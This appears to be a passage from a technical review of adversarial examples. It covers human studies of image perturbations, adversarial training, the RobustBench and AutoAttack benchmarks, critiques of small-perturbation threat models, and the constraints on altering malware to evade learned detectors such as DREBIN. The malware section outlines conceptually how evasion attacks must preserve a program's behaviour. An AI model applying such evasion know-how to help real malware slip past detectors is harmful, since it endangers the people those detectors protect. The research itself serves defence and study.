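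In another test, participants had to choose between two incorrect labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40 steps. For all three pairs of animals or vegetables, participants chose the attacker's label significantly more often than half the time. A general loss of image quality could not produce this preference. The preference was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

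The perturbation may still have worked partly by covering up important details. An upright perturbation might obscure a cat's ears while the upside-down one used as the control leaves them clear, so the control cannot rule this out. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% for the upright perturbations and 8.9% for the control.

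### Small perturbations without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and let people take as long as they wanted. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so participants could not base their choice on the object itself. About 100 people took part in each condition, and almost 400 in each of three experiments.

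| Experiment | The two copies | What the design controls for | Preference above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to networks | The question is a natural one | 3 to 5 points |
| Mirrored control | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored | Both perturbations have the same size and texture | 5 to 7 points |
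| Two targets | An omelette perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | The same pair appears with different questions | 5 to 7 points |

The experiments have different weaknesses. In the first, the attack might simply have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. In the second, the picture with the unmirrored perturbation looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people did not choose on that basis. The third is the most convincing, because a preference for the sharper or noisier copy cannot explain why people chose differently when the question changed. But participants had to judge which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted that in different ways.

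The preference grew with the budget and was detectable even at 2 steps, where Cohen's $d$ was about 0.2 in each experiment. At that budget in the two-target experiment, people chose the attacker's label on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. If an observer follows the perturbation on a share $s$ of trials and guesses on the rest, their rate of agreement with the attacker is

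$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

A rate of 52% then corresponds to following the perturbation on 4% of trials, and a rate of 85.3% to following it on about 71%. The human effect is real but amounts to only one extra choice in the attacker's favour for every 50 trials.

Choosing the more cat-like of two omelette pictures is also different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. When participants had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The forced choice reveals an influence that the visible object would normally mask, so it is a sensitive test of whether people respond to the perturbation at all, but a poor measure of how often an attack would fool them.

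The perturbations were also atypical. Veerabadran and colleagues made them using six networks together, and designed them to survive rotation, resizing and shifting. Menn and colleagues showed that combining many networks can bring out shapes that people recognise, so a standard attack on one network might influence people less.

In a separate experiment with a budget of 16 steps, people chose which picture looked more like the target. They strongly preferred pictures perturbed using vision transformers to those perturbed using convolutional networks ($d = 0.91$). The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation contained stronger edges.

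It is unclear why people resist these attacks so much better than networks. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may have different weaknesses that attacks on networks do not exploit. These experiments test people only with perturbations designed to fool networks, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

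### Human accuracy on attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures would also level off near 90%. They attributed the limit to pictures that no longer matched their original labels.

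If people would reject the original label for a tenth of the attacked pictures, a network with 100% robust accuracy would disagree with people on that tenth, much like the certified MNIST network in the previous section. The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate and would vary with the dataset, attack and budget. But a perfect score is a sensible goal only if someone has checked that the original labels still fit the attacked pictures.

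### Models in place of people

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers use models as substitutes. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack on people costs about £215, while having GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rate the pictures costs less than $5. For four of the attacks, GPT-4o rated between 89% and 95% of the pictures as suspicious. For AdvPP, it rated only 29% as suspicious, and its average rating was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52. GPT-4o is therefore of limited use for deciding whether an attack is imperceptible, because it missed the most convincing one.

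Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse of the usual attack: large, visible changes that leave the network's answer correct but make the object hard for people to recognise. He tested five people but relied mainly on models as substitutes, chiefly a second network with a different design. The table compares the second network's accuracy with people's on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and on pictures with random noise of the same L2 size.

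| L2 size | People, altered pictures | Second network, altered pictures | People, random noise | Second network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 49% | 5% | 15% |

The original network classified all the altered pictures correctly. The second network did much better than people on the largest alterations but worse on moderate noise, so no single correction would make it an accurate substitute for human observers.

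The human figures for the altered pictures in the table are rough, because each comes from only 12 to 19 judgements. People could also answer "cannot tell", and did so on 83% of trials with the largest alterations, while the network always had to name a class. Even so, the gap between people and the network at the largest alterations is too wide to be explained by chance alone. Borji describes the human test as a pilot, and it concerns large changes, so it doesn't show whether people notice small ones or are influenced by them.

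## Whether small changes are the right test of robustness

The standard test of robustness counts how often a network still gives the right label after the worst change an attack can find within a small budget. Researchers often justify the budget by saying that people cannot see such changes, which is only sometimes true. A better justification does not mention visibility at all. It has two premises:

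1. A small enough change to a picture leaves the correct label unchanged.
2. A reliable classifier gives the same answer to two pictures that have the same correct label.

If both are true, a classifier that labels a picture correctly but changes its answer somewhere within the budget has a fault.

### The premises and their use

Goodfellow and colleagues limited the first premise, that a small enough change never alters the correct label, to problems with well-separated classes. Changing each value by at most one brightness step per stage can turn any 8-bit picture into any other in at most 255 stages. If a change that small never altered the correct label, all pictures would have the same label, including a 3 and an 8. The premise can therefore hold only for pictures that show one thing clearly, as most test pictures do, and only for changes up to some size. It is hard to dispute at one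 brightness step, but the invariance attacks of Tramèr and colleagues show that it fails for many MNIST digits at 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range.

The second premise follows from what a classifier is for, but it applies to visible changes too. If someone scribbles in the corner of a photograph of a cat, the correct label is still "cat", and a reliable classifier should still give that label. The argument shows that errors within the budget are faults, but not that they are the only faults or the most serious ones. In his 2022 essay, Borji accordingly drops the limit on size and counts any altered picture as adversarial if the correct label is the same and the model now gets it wrong.

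Researchers keep changes small for practical reasons. They assume that a change within the budget preserves the label, so nobody has to ask a person for it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. With an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps, the label of one CIFAR-10 picture can be reused for up to $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. The budget also gives attackers and defenders a clear optimisation problem, and groups that use the same dataset, norm and budget can compare their scores.

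According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) intended the norm-bounded version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

### Adversarial training

The test also suggests a way to train networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each training picture with the loss on a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method:

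$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, L\big(x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\; y\big)$$

They recomputed the altered copies as the network changed, so that the attack always targeted its current state. On MNIST digits attacked with a budget of 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4% on average. Errors on unaltered digits also fell slightly in these experiments, from 0.94% to 0.84% on one network. The 17.9% covers only a one-step attack, so it is weak evidence of how the network would have fared against an iterative one.

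Mądry and colleagues later stated the general problem as a minimum over the network's parameters $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} L_\theta(x+r,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the budgeted attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacker's pictures. In practice, the two alternate:

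1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the current network to approximate the worst perturbation of each picture.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier had a score of 1, which gives a logistic loss of $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.31. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.47. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the loss after the attack, rather than the loss on the original image as in ordinary training. For any linear classifier with two classes, the attacker can lower the score by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so adversarial training discourages weight on a pixel unless that pixel helps the score enough to outweigh the added risk.

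Deep networks have no such formula, so the method depends on how good the attack is. A network trained against a poor attack may learn to resist only that attack. A better attack takes more computation because every step needs another gradient. Training with three attack steps takes roughly four times as much per batch as ordinary training.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every such change, so researchers run attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

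By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. They describe a useful warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, for example against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the model's parameters and copy the black-box attack, so if the white-box attack does worse, something is wrong with that attack.

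AutoAttack is the usual remedy. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- **Auto-PGD** is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The first version uses cross-entropy loss.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** uses a ratio of differences between logits as its loss. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation would not protect a network from it.
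- **Targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary** is a minimising attack that, like DeepFool, looks for a nearby decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** changes square patches of the picture at random and needs no gradients.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has scored published defences since 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity attacks from late 2020, each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The leading network scored 65.87% and Mądry and colleagues' network 44.04%. Four published defences scored less than 2%, and an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures scored zero.

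Even good attacks can miss pictures that other attacks succeed on. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that change only a few pixels, GRS and sAA. Across the CIFAR-10 networks in the study, GRS succeeded on 455 pictures that sAA missed, and sAA on 263 that GRS missed. Using either attack alone would have made the networks look more robust than they were. For this reason, the RobustBench leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defences.

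### Current scores and their cost

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each of the four lists as of July 2026. CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
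|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 steps | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8 steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4 steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use a 2024 method called MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. RobustBench had no network newer than 2024 when Bunzel checked it, so there may be better networks that nobody has submitted.

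Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has risen slowly, from 65.87% in late 2020 to 75.28% now. It is still well below the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people viewing attacked images.

The last two columns of the table overstate how much accuracy networks lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. Bunzel therefore compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design where published figures existed. On unaltered pictures, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include some old and rather weak defences.

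Non-robust features would explain at least part of this drop in accuracy, since a network that stops using them loses patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of the pictures a system receives. Let the ordinary network's accuracy be $a$ on unaltered pictures and zero on attacked ones, and let the robust network's be $c$ and $r$. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall if

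$$q > \frac{a - c}{a - c + r}$$

When the leading CIFAR-10 network under the L-infinity budget is compared with the best ordinary network, this share is about 7%. For ImageNet it is about 16%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. For example, a bank may accept many small errors to prevent one successful fraud. The calculation still shows how much an engineer has to assume about attackers before choosing the robust network, including that they will stay within the budget.

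### Attackers and what they may change

Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether any such attackers exist. They grouped attackers by what each may submit to the classifier and looked for a real case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
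| Any input that looks genuine to people | A disguise that has to fool face-recognition cameras while guards are watching |
| Any input that carries certain content | A spam advertisement, or a malicious program that still has to work |
| Any input at all | Something that unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

The boxing match is a good example because people do watch the altered video. But these viewers want the attack to succeed, and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of somebody else's television. Spammers don't need an original, since they can make a picture from scratch.

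Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change may help an attacker, who might be able to deny having done anything or use the same trick for longer before someone notices. Someone who alters their own photographs to confuse face recognition would also prefer them to look good. But none of these people would give up because a careful observer could detect some grain in the image, and they would try a visible change if an invisible one failed.

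The usual motivating examples in the literature looked weak under this examination. In one, a forger alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A bank teller who later compared the picture with the transaction would reverse the transaction, so ordinary forgery might work better. In another, a driver alters a number plate to defeat traffic cameras. A reading error could send the photograph to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better to obscure the plate from people as well.

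Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard small-change rules to secure a real system. The five of them could have missed an example, but researchers who claim to improve security should be able to name the system they are protecting.

### Glasses, stickers, patches and rotations

Many demonstrated attacks are plainly visible. Specially printed eyeglass frames can make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier misread it. Borji reproduces a picture of a banana that a network labels "toaster" when a printed patch is beside it. Rotating or shifting a picture, without adding any pattern, can also cause a misclassification.

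A person can still recognise the face, the sign and the banana, so all of these changes preserve the correct label. Most are also far outside the usual budgets. A small patch can turn black pixels white, which exceeds any small L-infinity budget, and a slight rotation changes nearly every pixel around an edge.

Borji argues that a change's visibility matters only if someone checks the inputs. A company that verifies millions of faces automatically does so to avoid having a person look at each one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that strange glasses worn to fool the camera may not be the best choice where guards are present, because an attacker would rather have a convincing disguise that fools both the guard and the camera.

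They make a similar objection to the stop sign attack. Making stickers that fool a particular classifier takes expertise, and the stickers may not work on another system, whereas anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it down. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones however good its classifier is. This objection applies to visible stickers as much as to invisible noise. The sticker demonstrations show that an attack can be visible and still work, but not that criminals would use either kind.

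In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. These errors do not count as adversarial examples under the narrower definition, but they may be just as useful to an attacker. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the leading L-infinity network on RobustBench is wrong 6.4% of the time, nearly 13 times as often as the best ordinary network. The defence therefore makes the network more vulnerable to an attacker who can try only a few unaltered pictures.

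Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that the number of errors is often less important than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered picture for each original at a given budget. These are a negligible share of all possible pictures, yet they fool most undefended networks very reliably. An ordinary test error may be harder to exploit because the attacker has to find it by chance. He therefore wanted engineers to weigh both kinds of error by how often they expect attacks, as in the calculation above.

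### Robustness outside the budget

The small-change test would still be useful for security if networks that passed it also resisted larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been the best defence on that dataset and had withstood many attempts to break it within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they let an attack freely change the background, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This method needed no knowledge of the network, and half the time it found an error within six attempts.

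The digits remained readable in both tests. A network can therefore be very robust to changes within its perturbation budget and fail immediately on changes outside it. MNIST may exaggerate the problem, because its backgrounds are almost always black and training never required the network to ignore anything there.

Results on photographs are similar. The network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained only on L-infinity changes classified almost no pictures correctly under all five of their other attacks. Even training within an LPIPS budget left about two-thirds of the pictures vulnerable.

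Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked a broader question: do robust networks divide pictures into categories as people do? They took four ImageNet networks trained with an L-infinity budget of 4 steps, whose robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Using an image generator, they searched for pictures that made two of the networks disagree. If network 1 should answer $A$ and network 2 should answer $B$, the search minimised

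$$-\log F^{(1)}(x)_A - \log F^{(2)}(x)_B$$

where $F^{(1)}$ and $F^{(2)}$ are the two networks' probabilities. The result might be a picture that one network confidently labels "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

People mostly agreed with each other. The majority choice of the others predicted a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, the networks predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

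Those last figures had to average about 50% across the four networks, however human-like the networks were. Each picture had two possible answers, and the two networks being compared always gave opposite ones, so exactly one of them agreed with the participant. The result does show that no network was much closer to human judgment than the others. If one network's boundaries had matched people's, it would have agreed with the participants in most of its comparisons.

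A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusually difficult, so the 14-point gap is not a reliable estimate for ordinary photographs.

Robust training seems to make networks somewhat more like people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which, when robust and ordinary networks classified a picture differently, people's answers tended to match the robust network's. They also cite studies in which pictures designed to influence robust networks influenced people's answers and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. The effect is only partial, however, and a network's robust accuracy score does not measure how strong it is in that network.

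### Which claims the test supports

Defenders of the small-change test can answer that it is a minimal requirement rather than a model of how criminals act. An attacker who can make any label-preserving change can also make a small one, so a network's accuracy against the freer attacker cannot be higher than its accuracy against the restricted one. As long as changes of 4 steps preserve the label, the 62.12% on ImageNet is an upper limit on accuracy against every attacker who can make those changes and more. A network that fails the test therefore also fails against freer attackers, but one that passes may still fail on changes outside the budget.

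Small perturbations are also useful for studying networks, whether or not an attacker would use them. The work on linear sums, non-robust features and superposition uses them to find out what a classifier responds to. Goodfellow made a similar point in a note added to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggesting that basic research on small perturbations might later help with security as well. In 2020, the RobustBench team also pointed to uses in transfer learning, in interpreting networks and in improving their accuracy on new data.

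This reply preserves many claims. Szegedy and colleagues' discovery stands, because a network that changes its answer when the picture has hardly changed is plainly not recognising objects as people do. Comparisons between training methods at a stated norm and budget also stand, provided the attacks were strong enough. Explanations of why small perturbations fool networks hold even if no attacker ever uses such perturbations.

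Calling robustness to small changes a minimal requirement does not justify claims about security. Gilmer and colleagues quote a paper that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs", and they found similar statements in many others. A network must resist small changes if it is to resist every possible attacker, but this may be a low priority against likely attackers, particularly if it makes ordinary errors more common. Nor does the argument justify inferring human-like vision from high robust accuracy, an inference that the results of Reznik and colleagues contradict. On MNIST, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 or 0.4, the requirement is no longer minimal, because it requires a network to keep labels that people would change.

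Gilmer and colleagues suggest a supplementary test that is closer to what a real system will face. Researchers would collect many families of label-preserving changes, such as rotations, lines and new backgrounds, leave some families out of training and test the network on those. This avoids the problem of finding the worst change within a budget, for which no efficient exact method is known. It would also reveal whether a network had learned to resist only one kind of change. A determined attacker could still choose a change the researchers had not included, so a good score would be evidence of general robustness but would not guarantee it.

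## The constraints that replace imperceptibility in malware

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting someone's files until they pay a ransom. Gilmer and colleagues' list of attackers includes one whose malicious program must get past a detector and still work. Such attackers are real. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that ransomware developers earn nothing if an antivirus product stops their program from running, whereas image classification has few adversaries of this kind. They think most research has concentrated on images partly because a complete attack on a security product is much harder to carry out.

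The definition of an adversarial example still applies to malware. A detector correctly labels a program malicious, someone alters the program, and the detector labels the result harmless although it is still malicious. A program is malicious because of what it does, so if the alteration stops it from doing any harm, "harmless" is the correct label. A label-preserving change to malware is therefore one that preserves the harmful behaviour, regardless of how the change looks.

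### How a detector turns a program into features

Traditional antivirus products compare files with patterns taken from known malware. Learned detectors are meant to recognise new malware as well, and like image classifiers they usually need a list of numbers as input. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two ways to get these numbers. Static analysis examines the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and records what it does. Dynamic analysis takes more time and equipment than static analysis, and it can fail if the malware checks for a sandbox.

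DREBIN, a well-known static detector for Android apps, represents each app as a long list of 1s and 0s. Each entry is 1 if the app has a certain feature, such as requesting a particular permission or containing a particular web address, and 0 if it doesn't. *DeepTrust* (2025) reports that the list has up to 1,461,078 entries. DREBIN's classifier is linear, like the early spam filters, and labels an app malicious if the app's score is above a threshold.

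Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use two terms to keep the app and the list apart. The problem space contains the real objects, such as apps or pictures. The feature space contains the vectors that the model computes with. A feature mapping, written $\varphi$, takes an object $z$ from the problem space and returns its vector:

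$$x = \varphi(z)$$

For DREBIN, $z$ is an app and $x$ is its list of zeros and ones.

### Vectors that belong to no program

The distinction hardly matters for pictures. Any list of 784 whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a valid grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, even if it shows only noise. Rosenberg and colleagues note that an attacker can change the colour of every pixel without creating an "invalid picture". Gradient attacks often produce fractions that the attacker has to round, but rounding changes each value by at most half a brightness step.

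DREBIN's list allows $2^{1{,}461{,}078}$ combinations of features, but few of them correspond to a working app because the features depend on one another. For example, a vector might include a call to a function but leave out other code that the call needs to run.

An attacker may therefore find a vector that the detector labels harmless but be unable to find a program with that vector. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Other vectors belong to many programs. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls feature extraction "lossy", meaning that it discards information, so the original program cannot be identified from its vector.

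By contrast, *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector that reads sandbox reports, and assumes that no two inputs share a feature vector, although some vectors have no valid input. That assumption cannot hold for DREBIN, because two apps can have the same DREBIN features and still do different things.

The feature mapping also determines how far an attacker can follow a gradient. An image network is differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient back to the pixels. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the mapping for images as differentiable but not invertible, while Gimenez and colleagues call it reversible. The descriptions differ because Pierazzi and colleagues use "features" to mean the activations inside the network, while Gimenez and colleagues mean the pixels themselves. The gradient reaches the pixels under either definition.

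The mapping from programs to features is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. An app either requests a permission or does not, so that feature is either 0 or 1 and has no useful rate of change. An attacker with the classifier's parameters can still work out which feature changes would lower the score, but cannot tell from the gradient how to rewrite the program to make them. NIST cites two studies, covering network traffic, malicious web domains and phishing, in which attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced examples that could not exist.

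Pierazzi and colleagues list white-box attacks on malware detectors in which gradients served as a rough guide, so Gimenez and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that attacks on real programs are almost always black-box. None of the listed attacks could apply the gradient directly to the program, the way the fast gradient sign method applies it to a picture.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about when a real attack exists. First, a real attack requires a successful vector among those the attacker's constraints permit, so a defender who could rule out every such vector would also rule out every real attack. Second, a successful permitted vector is enough if the attacker can turn any permitted vector into a real object that matches it exactly. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

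An altered feature vector may not correspond to any real program, so a vector that fools a malware detector is not evidence that a program could fool it. The competition described in *DeepTrust* therefore tested altered vectors and altered apps on separate tracks.

### The four constraints

In an attack on real objects, the attacker looks for a transformation $T$ of an object $z$ such that the classifier mislabels the result, $T(z)$. Earlier papers had mentioned requirements for $T$ in passing. Pierazzi and colleagues organized them into four constraints that apply to images, sound, text and programs.

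**Available transformations** are the edits the attacker can make. In a picture, the attacker can change any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255, and Rosenberg and colleagues add that every pixel is equally easy to change. In a program, some edits are much harder than others. The attacker can often add something where removing something would break the program. Other edits require the source code, and Gimenez and colleagues point out that criminals who obtain their malware as a service may not have it.

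**Preserved semantics** means that the altered object keeps its meaning. A picture must still show the same thing, which researchers usually try to ensure by limiting how much its pixels change, and a program must still do what the attacker needs it to do.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence by a chosen set of tests. If $b_\tau(z)$ is the behaviour of program $z$ in test $\tau$, the altered program has to satisfy

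$$b_\tau(T(z)) = b_\tau(z) \quad \text{for every test } \tau$$

The tests may compare only the program's output, or also the sequence of instructions it carries out. Passing them shows only that the original and altered programs agree on those tests. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a program's behaviour can depend on the input it receives on the victim's computer, so an altered program has to work with any input it might receive there.

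The tests are a proxy for behaviour, much as a pixel budget is a proxy for the correct label, but they fail in different ways. A picture within the budget can show something different from the original, and a picture outside it can show the same thing. A broken program can pass the tests, but a program fails them only if its behaviour has changed, though the attacker may not care about that change.

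**Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine example of its kind. Image attacks usually rely on the pixel budget for this too. When Pierazzi and colleagues describe Carlini and Wagner's attack in terms of the four constraints, they list the same limit on the norm under both semantics and plausibility. That limit has to ensure both that the picture keeps its label and that nobody notices the change, which are two of the claims often conflated in the word "imperceptible".

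Running a piece of malware shows whether it works. Checking its plausibility means reading it to see whether it looks genuine, which is harder to automate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a study on disguising who wrote a piece of source code, in which the researchers surveyed developers to find out whether the altered code looked like a person had written it.

**Robustness to preprocessing** concerns what happens to the object before the classifier receives it. Compressing a picture or filtering out its noise can remove a fine perturbation. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack did not explicitly take any such step into account. A malware scanner may similarly remove redundant code before it extracts the features. If $A$ is one of these steps, the constraint is

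$$A(T(z)) = T(z)$$

This condition is stricter than an attacker needs, since it requires the step to leave the altered object unchanged. JPEG compression changes at least a few values in almost every photograph, so hardly any altered photograph would meet the condition, even if it still fooled the classifier after compression.

The constraint also helps defenders. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that the features an attack loses in preprocessing are often ones the classifier should never have relied on. They mention detectors for malicious PDF files in which the presence of fonts had become an important clue. Fonts do not make a document dangerous, and a developer who notices such a feature can remove it.

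Together, the four constraints determine which changes to the feature vector are possible, but limits on the features alone may not capture every constraint. For example, an attacker may need to keep a program about as large as ordinary ones, which no limit on DREBIN's binary features can express.

### Side-effect features

A small invented detector shows how the constraints can defeat an attack that looks successful in feature space. It has five yes-or-no features and labels a program malicious if this score is above zero:

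$$s = 2a + 1.5b - c - 0.8d + 0.6e - 2$$

A malicious program has features $a$ and $b$, needs both to work, and has none of the others. Its score is $2 + 1.5 - 2 = 1.5$, so the detector catches it.

If the attacker could edit the vector freely, setting $a$ to 0 would be enough, because it lowers the score to −0.5. But the program needs $a$, so the attacker can only add features. Adding $c$ alone lowers the score to 0.5, and adding $d$ alone lowers it to 0.7. Adding both lowers it to −0.3, which the detector would label harmless.

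Suppose the material that adds $d$ to a real program also adds $e$. The altered program then has all five features and a score of 0.3, so the detector still catches it.

| Intended change | Vector $(a, b, c, d, e)$ | Score | Label | Does a working program have this vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | Malicious | Yes |
| Remove $a$ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | Harmless | No, the program needs $a$ |
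| Add $c$ and $d$ | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | −0.3 | Harmless | No, $d$ brings $e$ with it |
| Add $c$ and $d$, with $e$ as a result | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | Malicious | Yes |

Pierazzi and colleagues call $e$ a side-effect feature. It changes only because the altered object has to be a real one that meets the constraints. If $\delta$ is the intended change to the vector and $\eta$ contains the side effects, the real program's vector is

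$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

In the example, $\delta = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$ and $\eta = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$.

Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hinder the attacker. If the weight of $e$ were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the final score would be −0.1 and the detector would miss the program. If the weight were negative, the side effect would make the program look even more harmless.

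Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to the projection step in numerical optimisation, which projected gradient descent uses to bring a picture back within its budget. A malware attacker also has to get from an impossible vector to a possible one, but has no formula for the nearest working program. The same addition can also have different side effects in different programs. For example, it has none in a program that already contains $e$. Attackers therefore generally cannot calculate the exact effect on the score in advance.

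The program in the example cannot evade this detector. Because $a$ and $b$ are fixed, and $e$ is present whenever $d$ is, the program can reach only six of the 32 possible vectors. Their scores range from 0.3 to 2.1, so the detector labels all six malicious. Researchers who attacked only the vector would have counted the score of −0.3 as a success. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that the set of working variants that a detector misclassifies may be empty, in which case no search method can succeed.

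An attack's side effects depend on which features the detector uses and which edits the attacker makes. They can occur outside malware, and some attacks on malware have none. Pierazzi and colleagues put them at zero for the image attack, since changing one pixel leaves the others alone, and also for one of the attacks on Windows programs in their comparison.

### The size of the change

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe preserving a program's function as a hard constraint and limiting the total change as a soft one. If the program stops working, the attack has failed, however little the attacker changed. A large change may be undesirable, but no particular size makes the program useless.

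Gimenez and colleagues say the difference arises because the victim never looks at the program's bytes. They contrast malware with a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. The sender wants a spam filter to miss the logo and the recipient to recognise it, so the sender can change the picture only a little. Someone who runs a malicious program sees at most what it displays, so the attacker can alter the file heavily without losing anything.

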